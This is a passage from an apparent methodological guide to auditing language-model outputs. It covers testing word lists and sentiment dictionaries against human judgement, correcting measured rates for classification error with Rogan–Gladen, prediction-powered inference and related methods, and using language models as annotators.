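V is the variance of the true slant and E is the variance of the errors. A correlation of 0.853 means that V is 2.67 times E, and a correlation of 0.444 means that V is 0.25 times E. The square root of 2.67 / 0.25 is about 3.3, so a difference in how much slant varies could explain the gap between the correlations on its own only if the standard deviation of slant were about three times as large in the originals as in the generated headlines. That is possible, because the team noticed that the models' headlines varied little.

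Auditors often borrow word lists that were tested on newspapers. Chatbot answers often give a paragraph to each side, which newspaper articles mostly don't do, and an answer that reports what supporters and critics say will contain the charged vocabulary of both. Even a list that did well on journalism therefore needs a new test on the models' output.

### Bedtime stories for sons and daughters

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) ran a very large word-list audit in *Once Upon a Bias*, then checked each of its categories against human judgement. They asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. Each prompt specified one of 12 storytellers (from mother to family doctor), one of 35 countries as the family's origin, and whether the child was a son or a daughter.

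The team requested five stories for each combination, or 16 × 35 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 67,200 in total. Removing refusals, failed responses and fragments left 62,873. The team then compared the 62,711 stories whose combination of model, storyteller and country had at least one valid story for each sex.

The word lists came from earlier research. The two most important cover agency, which includes initiative and assertiveness, and communion, which includes kindness and cooperation. The program matched words, stems and phrases, and didn't separately count the words inside a matched phrase. It used grammatical analysis and a three-word window to find negations. It didn't count negated matches toward their own category or the opposite one, so "not kind" would count as neither kind nor unkind. The team then divided the counts by story length.

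These are the results for the four categories that the team could check properly against human readers. The rates are matches per 1,000 words, and the last column gives the rank correlation between word counts and human judgement:

| Category | Daughters | Sons | Difference for sons | Match with human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% | 0.672 |
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% | 0.249 |
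| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% | 0.044 |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% | 0.120 |

The differences are small but consistent. Stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words in the pooled figures for every country and every storyteller. The interval for agency is 7.8 to 9.3 percent. In a 150-word story, the agency difference is 0.4 words, or two extra agency words in every five stories.

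For the human check, three reviewers read 50 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story for a son and one for a daughter, from the same model, storyteller and country. The reviewers rated which story emphasized each quality more, on a five-point scale, and they agreed well (alpha was at least 0.758 in every category). The team then compared the reviewers' median ratings with the differences in word counts.

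Only communion passed, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.813. The intervals for the other three all included zero.

#### What remains of the agency finding

Models use words from the agency list more often in stories for sons, but the human check doesn't support the further claim that sons hear about characters with more initiative. With 50 pairs, a correlation of 0.249 could reflect a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.5, so the list may measure agency weakly or not at all. Muthukumarana and colleagues accept that their counts mainly describe language use, but their abstract presents the result as a difference in "narrative framing".

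Weak agreement on single pairs doesn't rule out a real average difference. The list's errors will mostly cancel out over 60,000 stories if they are unrelated to the child's sex, but they may well be related. The counts cover every character, so a commanding dragon raises the score as much as a resourceful child does. If models put more such dragons in stories for sons, the agency count for those stories will rise even if the boys in them do nothing.

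Communion may be easier to count because stories tend to state it outright, with characters who are kind or who share their food. Stories often convey agency through the plot. For example, a girl who opens the sluice before the flood arrives shows initiative, but a program that searches for words like "determined" will miss it.

Comparing the reviewers' average agency ratings for sons' and daughters' stories would test the claim directly. The paper doesn't report those averages, and 50 pairs would have been too few anyway. A typical story contains about five agency words. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the difference between two stories has a standard deviation of about 3.2 words. Reliably detecting an average difference of 0.4 words would then take more than 450 pairs, and even more if readers' impressions are only loosely related to the counts.

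The team also combined the two categories into one score for the balance between agency and communion, which correlated with the human ratings at 0.492. Communion can account for most of this correlation. If the two categories vary equally and independently, the correlation for their difference is the average of the separate correlations, (0.249 + 0.672) / 2 = 0.46. The combined score can therefore do fairly well even though the agency category failed when tested separately.

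The balance can also shift for different reasons in different models. Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about as many communion words. GPT-4.1 used fewer communion words for sons, while its difference in agency words was close to zero and changed sign between the five rounds of stories. If a report gave only the combined score, both models would appear to portray sons as more assertive, although nearly all of GPT-4.1's shift came from communion words.

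The largest percentage difference was in career words, which were more than twice as frequent in stories for sons. But the career list has only eight entries. They matched 320 times in the whole collection and twice in the 50 pairs, which was too few for the reviewers to check the list.

### Dictionaries and the news

Communication researchers have often run this kind of test on dictionaries of positive and negative words, with discouraging results. *What's the Tone?* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues, 2020) compared seven measures with human coding of 4,640 headlines of Dutch economic news. Five were ready-made tools with large vocabularies, one was a 65-word list of hopeful and fearful words written for economic news, and one was the single word "recession".

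Economic news should be an easy case, since nearly everyone regards rising unemployment as bad. The human coders judged 1,524 of the headlines negative, and the measures found these:

| Measure | Headlines flagged as negative | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recession" | 6 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 65-word list | 99 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| LIWC | 471 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Pattern | 692 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| DANEW | 794 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
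| SentiStrength | 1,158 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Polyglot | 1,158 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

Polyglot had the best recall of negative headlines but still missed more than 60 percent of them. It also had by far the best recall of positive headlines. Overall, it labelled 44 percent of headlines correctly, while the one-word list got 43 percent right by labelling almost everything neutral. Polyglot was therefore barely more accurate than a rule that labels every headline neutral.

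The tools didn't agree well with one another either. Krippendorff's alpha between any two of them was at most 0.36, so two researchers using different tools on the same articles could easily reach different conclusions.

Some of this gap arises because the coders and the tools measured different things. The coders judged how a headline portrayed the economy, while the tools scored all of its words, including those about something else. Boukes and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. The same problem arises when an auditor uses a general sentiment tool to measure hostility to migrants.

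The small list's agreement with the coders rose from 0.07 on shorter texts to 0.25 on full articles, close to Polyglot's 0.26 and well above that of three other large tools. A short list written for the subject can therefore do about as well as a huge general one if the texts are long enough to contain its words.

Averaging by week also raised the correlation between LIWC's scores and the coders', from 0.26 for single headlines to 0.60 for weekly averages, though with only 22 weeks the true value could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.82. Averaging reduces random errors, but it did not help with Pattern's scores on full articles, where the correlation was 0.11 for single articles and 0.09 for weekly averages.

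An auditor who compares models also works with averages, but averaging won't cancel errors that come from phrases one model uses often, because those errors recur in every batch of its output.

*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) also used Dutch economic headlines and tested more methods. None of the dictionaries came close to acceptable validity. Machine learning did substantially better, and trained coders and crowd workers did best. These methods were measuring tone, which is harder to tie to particular words than whether a headline calls a claim false. A narrow correction list is therefore more likely to be valid, but it still has to be tested separately.

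### When the choice of score decides the result

Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using ‘off-the-shelf’ dictionaries*, calculated 37 scores from eight existing dictionaries for 2.2 million New York Times articles published between 1980 and 2006. They deliberately tried each score, as a careless or dishonest researcher might, to test whether unusually positive or negative news helped predict unusually high or low approval of the US president beyond what past approval predicted.

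Nine of the 37 scores gave a statistically significant result. A researcher who tried only one dictionary could have reported a link or no link, depending on the dictionary, and one who tried them all could have published only the nine significant results.

Article length accounted for much of this. Length alone predicted presidential approval, perhaps because newspapers write longer articles when more is at stake. Six of the nine significant scores hadn't been divided by length. After Chan and colleagues divided them by length, only one of the six remained significant. That score counts harm words from a dictionary made to study moral language, most of which are words such as "war" and "attack". Chan and colleagues think it measures how much the newspaper wrote about conflict rather than the emotion in its articles.

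They also point out that the Bing Liu dictionary, made for product reviews, lists "trump" as a positive word. In an audit of headlines about American politics, "Trump is bad" would therefore score as neutral, while "Hillary is bad" would score as negative.

They advise against testing one hypothesis with several dictionaries unless the work is openly presented as exploratory. Boukes and colleagues, however, advise researchers to try several tools on hand-coded texts before choosing one. An auditor can follow both pieces of advice by choosing the measure that best matches the human labels, before seeing what any of the measures implies about the models, and then testing that measure on new labels. The auditor shouldn't run the whole audit with each dictionary and choose afterwards.

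### Agreement with a different method

Human labels can't fully validate a measure, because readers usually see one text at a time, while auditors draw conclusions about models. Other tests can reveal problems that don't show up in the labels.

One such test compares the measure with another measure of the same construct, but agreement is informative only if the two have different weaknesses. In Chan and colleagues' data, the positive and negative word counts from the General Inquirer, one of the oldest dictionaries, both mostly measured article length, with which they correlated at 0.919 and 0.868. As a result, the two counts correlated with each other at 0.85, even though they were meant to capture opposite tones.

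A partial correlation removes the influence of a third quantity. For two scores x and y and a third quantity z, it is:

r(x, y without z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Here, the numerator is 0.85 − 0.919 × 0.868 = 0.052 and the denominator is 0.196, so the correlation falls from 0.85 to about 0.27. An auditor who finds that two measures agree should recompute the correlation controlling for length and for anything else that might affect both, such as the topic or the number of names in the text.

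For the same reason, a second word list is a weak check on the first. Both will miss a correction that uses no listed word. A better second method for the Springfield headlines, one that doesn't depend on particular words, would be to show them to people and ask whether, going by the headline, anyone had eaten any pets.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

Editing real outputs is as useful for testing a word list as for testing a left–right axis. A correction label shouldn't change if we replace "false" with "untrue" or add a sentence about the weather, but it should change if we delete the only correcting word.

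The effect of answer length should be tested separately because language models differ greatly in how much they write. If every sentence has a 2 percent chance of triggering a false match, an answer of 10 sentences has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, and an answer of 30 sentences has a 45 percent chance. The model that writes longer answers will therefore look worse even if both models' sentences are equally good.

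Chan and colleagues recommend checking whether the score still correlates with answer length after any adjustment, and whether length alone reproduces the result. For the second check, an auditor ranks the models by average answer length. If that ranking matches the ranking by score, the auditor should cut every answer to its first ten sentences and run the measure again.

### Prediction of behaviour in real use

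A measure can match its labels, agree with other methods and stay the same after irrelevant edits, yet still be a poor guide to what a model does when people use it. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested this for gender and occupation by comparing the results of standard tests with longer texts of the kind people request: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for learners of English. The standard tests look at a single word, such as whether a model predicts "he" or "she" after a sentence about a doctor.

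They used three scores, each an average over occupations:

- Neutrality is the size of the gap between the male and female shares, ignoring its direction.
- Skew is the male share minus the female share.
- Stereotype is the share that fits the occupation's stereotype minus the share that goes against it.

Zero is the ideal on all three, but the scores can disagree sharply. Suppose that one model makes 90 percent of its engineers male and 90 percent of its nurses female, while another makes everyone male:

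| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stereotypes | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Makes everyone male | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first model is perfect on skew and the second is perfect on stereotype, though few people would call either of them unbiased.

The team used a keyword measure to decide whether each of the longer texts was about a man or a woman. In the paper's early version, *Bias in Language Models* (2024), the program counted male and female pronouns, chose the gender with more, and dropped texts that had none. This is about as reliable as keyword measurement gets, because English pronouns nearly always show the gender the writer has in mind. It can still fail, for example in a story about a female doctor who spends most of the plot looking for her lost son, where male pronouns may outnumber female ones.

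Results on the standard tests did not correlate significantly with results for longer texts. The early version covers seven models, including three sizes of Llama 2. The middle size was the least biased Llama on all three standard scores, but in only two of nine realistic comparisons, one for each combination of score and task. A size picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average.

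With only seven models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to reach significance, so Lum and colleagues could have missed a moderate link between the standard tests and real use. They rightly conclude only that there may not yet be evidence to justify relying on the standard tests. The models are also old, and the prompts didn't come from real users.

Results from the realistic tasks didn't agree much with one another either, so using realistic prompts doesn't solve the problem by itself. A model that treats men and women equally in bedtime stories may not do so in language exercises. The headline study is better than a one-word test because it used a task that newsrooms give to language models. But its correction rates may not carry over to article summaries or chatbot answers about the same rumour, let alone to other rumours.

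Newsrooms could supply the most useful evidence if editors kept both the headlines a model suggested and the ones they published. An auditor could then check whether newsrooms using models with worse correction scores also published more uncorrected claims. An experiment could test the effect on readers by showing one group a headline labelled "explicit correction" and another group one labelled "no correction", then asking both whether they believe the rumour. It would need about 290 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 20 and 30 percent belief.

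## Correcting audit results for classification errors

Testing shows an auditor how often a measure errs, but the published rates still contain those errors. Even a fairly accurate measure can get a rate badly wrong. Suppose that a word list has a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9:

| True rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14% |
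| 20% | 18% | 8% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 80% | 72% | 2% | 74% |

If a keyword list correctly classifies 90 percent of the responses that express a view and 90 percent of those that don't, its effect on the measured rate depends on how common the view is. At a true rate of 50 percent, misses and false alarms cancel out. At a true rate of 5 percent, the measured rate is 14 percent, nearly three times too high. These errors also shrink the differences between models. If two models have true rates of 5 and 20 percent, their measured rates are 14 and 26 percent, a gap of 12 points instead of 15.

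False positives and false negatives can partly cancel in one sample but may not in another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited language models that recommend products and films, using a second language model to judge whether each recommended title was in the catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled, so the 24 errors moved the overall rate by only four percentage points. A judge with the same recall and specificity could be much further off on recommendations with a different true rate.

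### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Medical tests have the same problem. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and worked out an adjustment. It starts from the two ways in which an item can end up flagged:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

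Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the first row of the table, this is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8, or 5 percent.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for one that flags items without the trait as often as items with it. When J is 0, the observed rate contains no information about the true rate. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

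Those numbers are estimates too, often from few labels. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study put the test's recall at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, and correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent. But the specificity comes from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been 5.7 percent.

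The formula for the variance shows how much this matters. With n items in the audit, m labelled true items and k labelled clean ones, it is:

variance = [observed × (1 − observed) / n + recall × (1 − recall) × true² / m + specificity × (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)² / k] / J²

In the HIV example, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so a 95 percent interval would run from below zero to nearly 10 percent. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the last term. When a feature is rare, (1 − true)² is close to 1 and true² is close to 0, so an auditor learns more from labelling extra items without the feature than items with it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labels between the two groups that shortens the interval.

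Too few labels can make the correction useless. For one of its film catalogues, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity from only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, write that the correction often gives negative rates. They also object that its usual form treats recall and specificity as exactly known.

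An auditor can allow for that uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random redraws of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, it redrew the 82 papers with replacement, drew new values for recall and specificity with a spread based on the number of labels behind them, and applied the correction. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the results. An auditor of headlines should likewise redraw whole articles rather than individual headlines, because headlines about the same article tend to share errors.

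### What happens when averages go into the formula

In Raman and colleagues' headline study, the keyword rules had an average recall of 0.813 and an average accuracy of 0.786. Half of all labels were "yes", so accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity, which implies a specificity of about 0.76. The rules would then wrongly flag about 24 percent of clean items.

The next table shows the study's "no correction" rates adjusted for classification errors, first with that specificity and then with two higher ones. Recall is 0.813 throughout.

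| Model | Published rate | Specificity 0.76 | Specificity 0.88 | Specificity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | −19.8% | 1.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.8% | −18.0% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.7% | −11.2% | 8.2% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.3% | −1.4% | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24.8% | 1.2% | 18.5% | 30.5% |

A rate of −18 percent is impossible, so the averaged figures can't be the error rates for this category. If the rules wrongly flagged 24 percent of clean headlines, they would flag at least 24 percent of any model's headlines, but they flagged 13.8 percent of Claude's. Replacing the negative rates with zero would hide this error.

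The impossible values do help limit the possible error rates. If the rules err equally often on every model, their specificity for "no correction" must be at least about 0.87, because a lower value would put GPT-4o's true rate below zero. Even with that limit, Claude's true rate could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 17 percent. Edwards and colleagues suggest this kind of exercise for researchers who have no validation data, excluding any combination of error rates incompatible with the observed rate.

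The ranking is the same in every column, and Claude's lead over LLaMA stays between 13.5 and 15.9 points in the two columns that are possible. The comparison therefore looks much more reliable than the rates, but only because the table assumes the rules work equally well on all five models.

### When errors differ between models

Suppose that two models both leave 20 percent of false claims uncorrected. The measure has a specificity of 0.95 for both, but it catches 90 percent of model A's failures and only 70 percent of model B's:

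| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Recall | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reported rate | 22% | 18% |
| Corrected with the average recall, 0.8 | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Corrected with each model's own recall | 20% | 20% |

Collecting more outputs wouldn't remove this false gap of four points. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the gap would be about seven times its standard error.

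Correcting both models with the same average recall makes the comparison worse, widening the false gap to 5.3 points. The formula divides the reported gap by J, which enlarges it whether or not it is real.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this in real data, using language models to mark two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one marker had a J of only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 but 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the wrong model was more accurate. In mathematics, the same marker's uncorrected scores also put the wrong model ahead, by 4.6 percentage points, when the true difference was 0.3 points in the other direction.

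Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a corrected comparison. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, the models don't share error rates. An interval that includes zero doesn't justify assuming that they share error rates, even with large samples, because models with different error rates can have the same J. For example, if recall is 0.9 and specificity 0.7 for one model, and the reverse for another, J is 0.6 for both, but at a true rate of 20 percent the reported rates are 42 and 22 percent. Auditors should therefore compare recall and specificity separately.

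That comparison requires many labels. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between recalls of 0.9 and 0.7, an auditor needs about 60 true items from each model, which means 300 random outputs per model if one in five is a true item. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* checked whether its judge, made by Anthropic, was more lenient on recommendations written by Claude. The judge understated the rate by 4.1 percentage points on Claude's titles and 3.9 points on the rest. The small gap is reassuring, but the reported error counts imply only about 200 labels in total, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

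A classifier's error rates can also differ between kinds of text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* estimated its classifier's error rates on comparisons that involved an AI review, then assumed the same rates held for pairs of human reviews. It calls this a "plausible but untested assumption". If the classifier is worse at detecting similar points in human prose, human reviewers will appear to agree less than they do.

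### Combining every score with a labelled sample

An auditor with a random sample of labelled outputs can skip recall and specificity and estimate the measure's net error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, call their version of this older idea from survey statistics prediction-powered inference. The estimate is:

estimate = automatic rate in all outputs − (automatic rate in labelled outputs − human rate in labelled outputs)

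Suppose a measure flags 24 percent of 10,000 outputs. Readers label another 500, drawn at random from the same collection. The measure flags 25 percent of those 500 and the readers flag 19 percent, so the measure overstates the rate by 6 points. The corrected estimate is 24 − 6 = 18 percent.

The 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / labelled outputs + variance of the automatic labels / all other outputs)

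An error here is the automatic label minus the human one, so it is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise. With 50 false positives and 20 false negatives among the 500, the variance of the errors is 70/500 − 0.06² = 0.136. The automatic labels have a variance of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.136/500 + 0.182/10,000), or 3.3 points.

The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 19 percent with a margin of error of 3.4 points, so running the measure on 10,000 more outputs has improved the estimate very little. This is true even though the measure's accuracy is 86 percent, which many auditors would be happy to report.

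#### When the measure adds more

The measure helps when its errors vary less than the human labels do. The share of outputs on which it and the readers differ should be well below true rate × (1 − true rate). In the example, that product is 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.154, and the disagreement is only slightly lower, at 0.14. With 10 false positives and 5 false negatives instead, disagreement would fall to 0.03 and the margin to 1.7 points. Getting that margin from human labels alone would take about 2,000 labels.

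The condition is much harder to meet for rare features. If 2 percent of outputs repeat a rumour uncorrected, the product is about 0.02, so a measure that is 97 percent accurate would give a less precise estimate than using the labels alone.

A later refinement gives the measure only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = human rate in labelled outputs + λ × (automatic rate in all other outputs − automatic rate in labelled outputs)

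Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the measure. In the example, 75 of the 125 flagged outputs are true (60 percent), as are 20 of the 375 unflagged ones (about 5 percent). A flagged output is therefore about 55 percentage points more likely to be true than an unflagged one, so counting a flag as a full "yes" gives it too much weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best weight, which yields a λ of 0.52 here. This is slightly below 0.55 because the larger sample also has some random error.

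| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measure | 24.0% | 0.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 19.0% | 3.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 17.5% | 4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 18.0% | 3.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.52 | 18.5% | 2.8 points |

The raw measure has by far the smallest margin but the worst estimate, since the margin reflects only chance variation. The weighted version is as precise as about 765 human labels, so using the measure saves labelling some 265 outputs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that, with a suitable weight, the variance is never larger than with the labels alone.

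Rogan–Gladen does worse here than using the labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that its variance in large samples is always larger than that of prediction-powered inference when both use the same random sample. However, Rogan–Gladen can use labels from elsewhere, such as last month's outputs, provided that recall and specificity haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference needs labels for a random sample of the outputs being audited, with a separate sample for each model.

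With 500 labels for each of two models and the precision in the example, the margin of error for the difference between the models is about 4 points. That is small enough to confirm a gap as large as the one between Claude and LLaMA in the headline study, but not the one-point gap between Claude and GPT-4o. The margin would be wider if the headlines came from the same few articles. The software that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) can help an auditor work out in advance how many labels are needed.

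### Design-based supervised learning

Auditors often label extra flagged outputs, so their sample isn't a simple random one. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method for such samples called design-based supervised learning. It requires every output to have a known chance of selection for human labelling, greater than zero. It then works in three steps:

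1. Train a model to predict the human label from the automatic label and anything else known about the output, such as its topic. The method splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so no output influences its own prediction.

2. Replace every output's label with an adjusted value. For an unlabelled output, this is the prediction. For a labelled one, it is the prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection.

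3. Average the adjusted values to get a rate, or use them as the outcome in a regression.

Suppose that the prediction for an output is 0.6 and that it had a 1 in 20 chance of selection:

| | Calculation | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| Not labelled | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Readers say yes | 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.05 | 8.6 |
| Readers say no | 0.6 − 0.6 / 0.05 | −11.4 |

These values have the right average, though they make no sense as individual labels. A true output gets 8.6 one time in twenty and 0.6 the other nineteen times, which averages exactly 1. A clean output averages 0. The averages stay correct even if the prediction is terrible, because a bad prediction adds only random variation. A very small chance of selection also adds random variation, because each label that disagrees with the prediction then has a very large effect on the estimate.

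Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 existing labelling tasks, using an older language model, flan-ul2, as the automatic measure. In each task they tried to estimate how common a category was from about 500 texts, of which people had labelled 100. These are four of the results, with the typical error in percentage points:

| Task | Accuracy of automatic labels | Automatic labels alone | Human labels alone | Design-based method |
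|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

For misinformation, 95 percent intervals based on the automatic labels contained the true rate less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the design-based intervals. The design-based method's gain over human labels alone is modest, equivalent to about 35 extra human labels for misinformation and almost none for toxicity. For emotion, the uncorrected automatic labels gave the closest estimates on average, but their intervals missed the true rate a third of the time. Without human labels, an auditor couldn't have known whether the automatic labels would give a good estimate for a particular task.

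The method requires all the texts to be available when the auditor draws the sample, so in an audit that runs for months, the auditor has to label a new sample after every model update.

Correcting intervals for classification error also means that more real differences go undetected. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a study of wrong conclusions drawn from language-model labels, found that corrections of this type reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels without any model labels often protected best against false positives.

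### Errors inside a regression

Auditors use regression to separate influences on an outcome, for example to test whether one model corrects fewer claims than another when the topic is held constant. A measure with errors can be the outcome (whether an answer leaves a claim uncorrected) or an explanatory variable (whether the answer is about immigration).

Random errors can make an effect appear where there is none when a regression has more than one explanatory variable. In the simplest linear regression, with one explanatory variable, they only make the effect look smaller. Many researchers believe this is true in general, which would make an uncorrected result a cautious one.

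Suppose that an auditor studies chat logs from two models that behave identically. Both leave 30 percent of claims about immigration uncorrected and 10 percent of other claims. But 80 percent of model A's conversations are about immigration, compared with 20 percent of model B's. A word list assigns the topic and is right 80 percent of the time, whatever the topic or model:

| | Model A | Model B |
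|---|---|---|
| Labelled "immigration": share really about it | 94% | 50% |
| Labelled "immigration": uncorrected | 28.8% | 20.0% |
| Labelled "other": share really about immigration | 50% | 6% |
| Labelled "other": uncorrected | 20.0% | 11.2% |

Model A appears almost nine points worse on both topics. The auditor has tried to make the groups comparable, but they still contain different mixtures of topics.

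*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) shows that this happens with real data and a good classifier. The study used 448,000 online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, and ran the same regressions with the human labels and with those of Google's Perspective classifier, which was 92 percent accurate. Perspective too often labelled comments as toxic when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when Perspective's labels were the outcome, but not when the human labels were. Using Perspective's labels as an explanatory variable instead obscured a direct link between likes and disclosing an identity.

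TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 published studies and found that 85 percent reported scores such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for classification errors. Those studies used classifiers trained on labelled examples, though TeBlunthuis and colleagues write that their argument also applies to dictionaries.

Maximum likelihood adjustment corrects for classification errors by fitting two models together. One describes the relationship the researcher is studying. The other describes how the automatic label depends on the true label and on other variables, so it can allow for a word list that makes more mistakes on one topic than on others. The method uses a human label where one exists. Where there is none, it considers both possible labels and weights each by its probability.

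They compared this with three existing methods in simulations with classifiers that were 72 to 74 percent accurate:

| Method | Random errors in an explanatory variable | Systematic errors in an explanatory variable | Random errors in the outcome | Systematic errors in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood adjustment | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Multiple imputation | Works | Works, less precisely | Fails | Fails |
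| Regression calibration | Works | Fails | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |
| Pseudo-likelihood | Fails | Fails | Nearly works | Fails |

The paper's overview lists multiple imputation as able to handle random errors in the outcome, but it failed to do so in the simulation. The uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign when the errors in an explanatory variable were systematic. With systematic errors in the outcome, the new method did much better than human labels alone, but only in large datasets.

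Researchers know how the errors arise in a simulation, but auditors have to make an assumption about this, and leaving out a variable that affects the errors can bias the result. Design-based supervised learning avoids this assumption when the measure is the outcome, so it is the safer choice in that case if the auditor controls the sampling.

### Choosing a method

1. Calculate the result from the human labels alone, with its margin. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend starting there, before building or testing any classifier. If the result already answers the question, no correction is necessary.

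2. Check the labelled sample. The measure should flag about the same share of the labelled outputs as of the rest, after any weighting. With 500 random labels and a rate of 24 percent, a gap of one point is normal, while a gap of six suggests that the sample isn't random.

3. Compare recall and specificity across the models, topics or months that the audit will compare. If they differ, or if there are too few labels to tell, don't share error rates between groups.

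4. Choose the correction that fits the claim and the labels:

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| A rate, with a random labelled sample from each model | Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight |
| A rate, with extra labels for some kinds of output | Design-based supervised learning |
| A regression with the measure as the outcome | Design-based supervised learning |
| A regression with the measure as an explanatory variable | Maximum likelihood adjustment, checked against a second method |
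| A rate, with labels from other but similar outputs | Rogan–Gladen, with a range of plausible error rates |
| No relevant labels | None: report how often the words occur, not how often the model fails |

5. Publish the raw, human-only and corrected results together, along with the two-by-two tables behind them.

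## Using a language model as the annotator

The main alternative to word lists and embeddings is to give a language model the codebook and have it label every output. Unlike a word list, a model can take a whole sentence into account, but its errors are harder to see and can change when the developer updates the model.

### Turning a codebook into a prompt

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses a prompt with seven parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the texts, the categories, the rules for assigning them, the exact label words, and an instruction to reason step by step. A program adds one text to the prompt, sends it to the model and stores the returned label. Clear rules improved agreement with human annotators, while giving the model a role made little difference.

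A rule written in a prompt can cover wording that nobody listed in advance. The word list for the pet rumour failed on "Nobody in Springfield is eating cats, police say" because the headline contains no correcting word. An auditor can instruct the model to count any denial by an official as an implicit correction, however the headline phrases it, and to ignore claims that a headline only quotes.

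The closest test of this kind of task is *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which labels where chatbots push back on a user's factual errors and where they affirm them. Pairs of native speakers agreed well in each language (kappa of at least 0.80). Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with them was lower, but still moderate to high. The kappa values may overstate human agreement, because annotators working in languages other than English started from labels suggested by the lead annotator.

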